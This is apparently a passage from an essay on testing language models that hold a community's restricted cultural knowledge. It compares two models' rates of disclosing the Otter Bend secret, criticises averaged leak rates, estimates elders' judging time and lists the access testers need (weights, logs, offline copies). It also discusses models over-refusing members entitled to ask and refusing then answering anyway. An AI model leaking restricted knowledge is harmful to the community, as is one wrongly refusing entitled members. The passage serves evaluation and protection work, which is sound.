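The first model disclosed the secret of what happens at Otter Bend four times, and its other 32 disputed replies were referrals. The second disclosed the secret 20 times and made no referrals. The two models look equally safe on average, so the average gives the programme no basis for choosing between them, even though Joseph's grandchildren would be five times as likely to get the secret from the second.

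The two models would also need different repairs. The programme could stop the first model's referrals by changing how that model replies to questions about places. The second model would probably need to be retrained or have the material removed entirely.

Averaging over people is no better, because the result depends on who joins. If Esther's panel has two members and Joseph's has ten, the average for the first model is

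(2 × 18% + 10 × 2%) / 12 ≈ 4.7%

The programme could lower its reported leak rate by recruiting more of Joseph's relatives.

It should instead publish each panel's rate within the community, along with the number of replies that both panels counted as leaks: 4 for the first model and 20 for the second. If the custodians have ruled for silence, Esther's rate measures how well the model keeps to the protocol. If they have ruled for referrals, Joseph's rate does, and every silence toward a member who asked is an over-refusal. If they haven't ruled, they can at least compare the two rates to see how much the result depends on their ruling.

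### Who can do the testing

Marivate argues that judging a language model's writing takes deep knowledge of the language and culture, not just literacy, and that the few people who have this knowledge often go unpaid. In a community with thirty fluent speakers, all over 65, judging the 600 replies at two minutes each would take 20 hours of the speakers' time, and the programme would need another 20 hours after every change.

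Software can do some of the checking. If the chatbot always refuses in the same words, a program can count the exact matches, so nobody has to read them. The match must cover the whole reply, since a model can refuse and then answer anyway. If 165 of the 180 replies that should be refusals match, the custodians need to read only the other 15, which takes half an hour. Learners can test the planted sentences and count over-refusals on open items. Fluent elders can then spend their time on replies that only they can judge, and the programme should pay them for it.

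Another language model can't replace the custodians in checking restricted items, because someone would first have to tell it the secret. If only one initiate still speaks the language, a second initiate who reads English can score the English half of the test, but nobody can check the first initiate's judgement of the other half. If no one entitled to know an item can read the model's replies, nobody can test that item, and the programme should leave it out of the model.

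The testers also need more than a chat window.

| Task | What testers need |
|---|---|
| Ask as different users | Test accounts for each kind of permission, and a copy of the system that runs offline |
| Find where a leak came from | The original base model, earlier versions of the adapters, and logs of which documents and adapters the system used |
| Score planted sentences or run membership tests | The model's weights, or at least the probability it gives to any text they choose |
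| Confirm that a story has gone | A list of the training files by item number |

The logs are also sensitive, because they could show that a man had asked about the women's songs, or which members were curious about Otter Bend. In a place like San Ramón, that could harm a family. For most tests, the system only needs to log the test accounts. If it also logs real users, the programme can leave out their names and delete the entries after a few weeks.

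A community that runs its own model can arrange all this. If a company runs the model, the community may be able to do only the first task, and unless the community has an offline copy, the company will receive every question the panels ask. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors include testing among the ten questions they would put to companies. When it asks about testing, a community could also ask for the weights, the logs and an offline copy, and have them written into the contract before it hands over any recordings.
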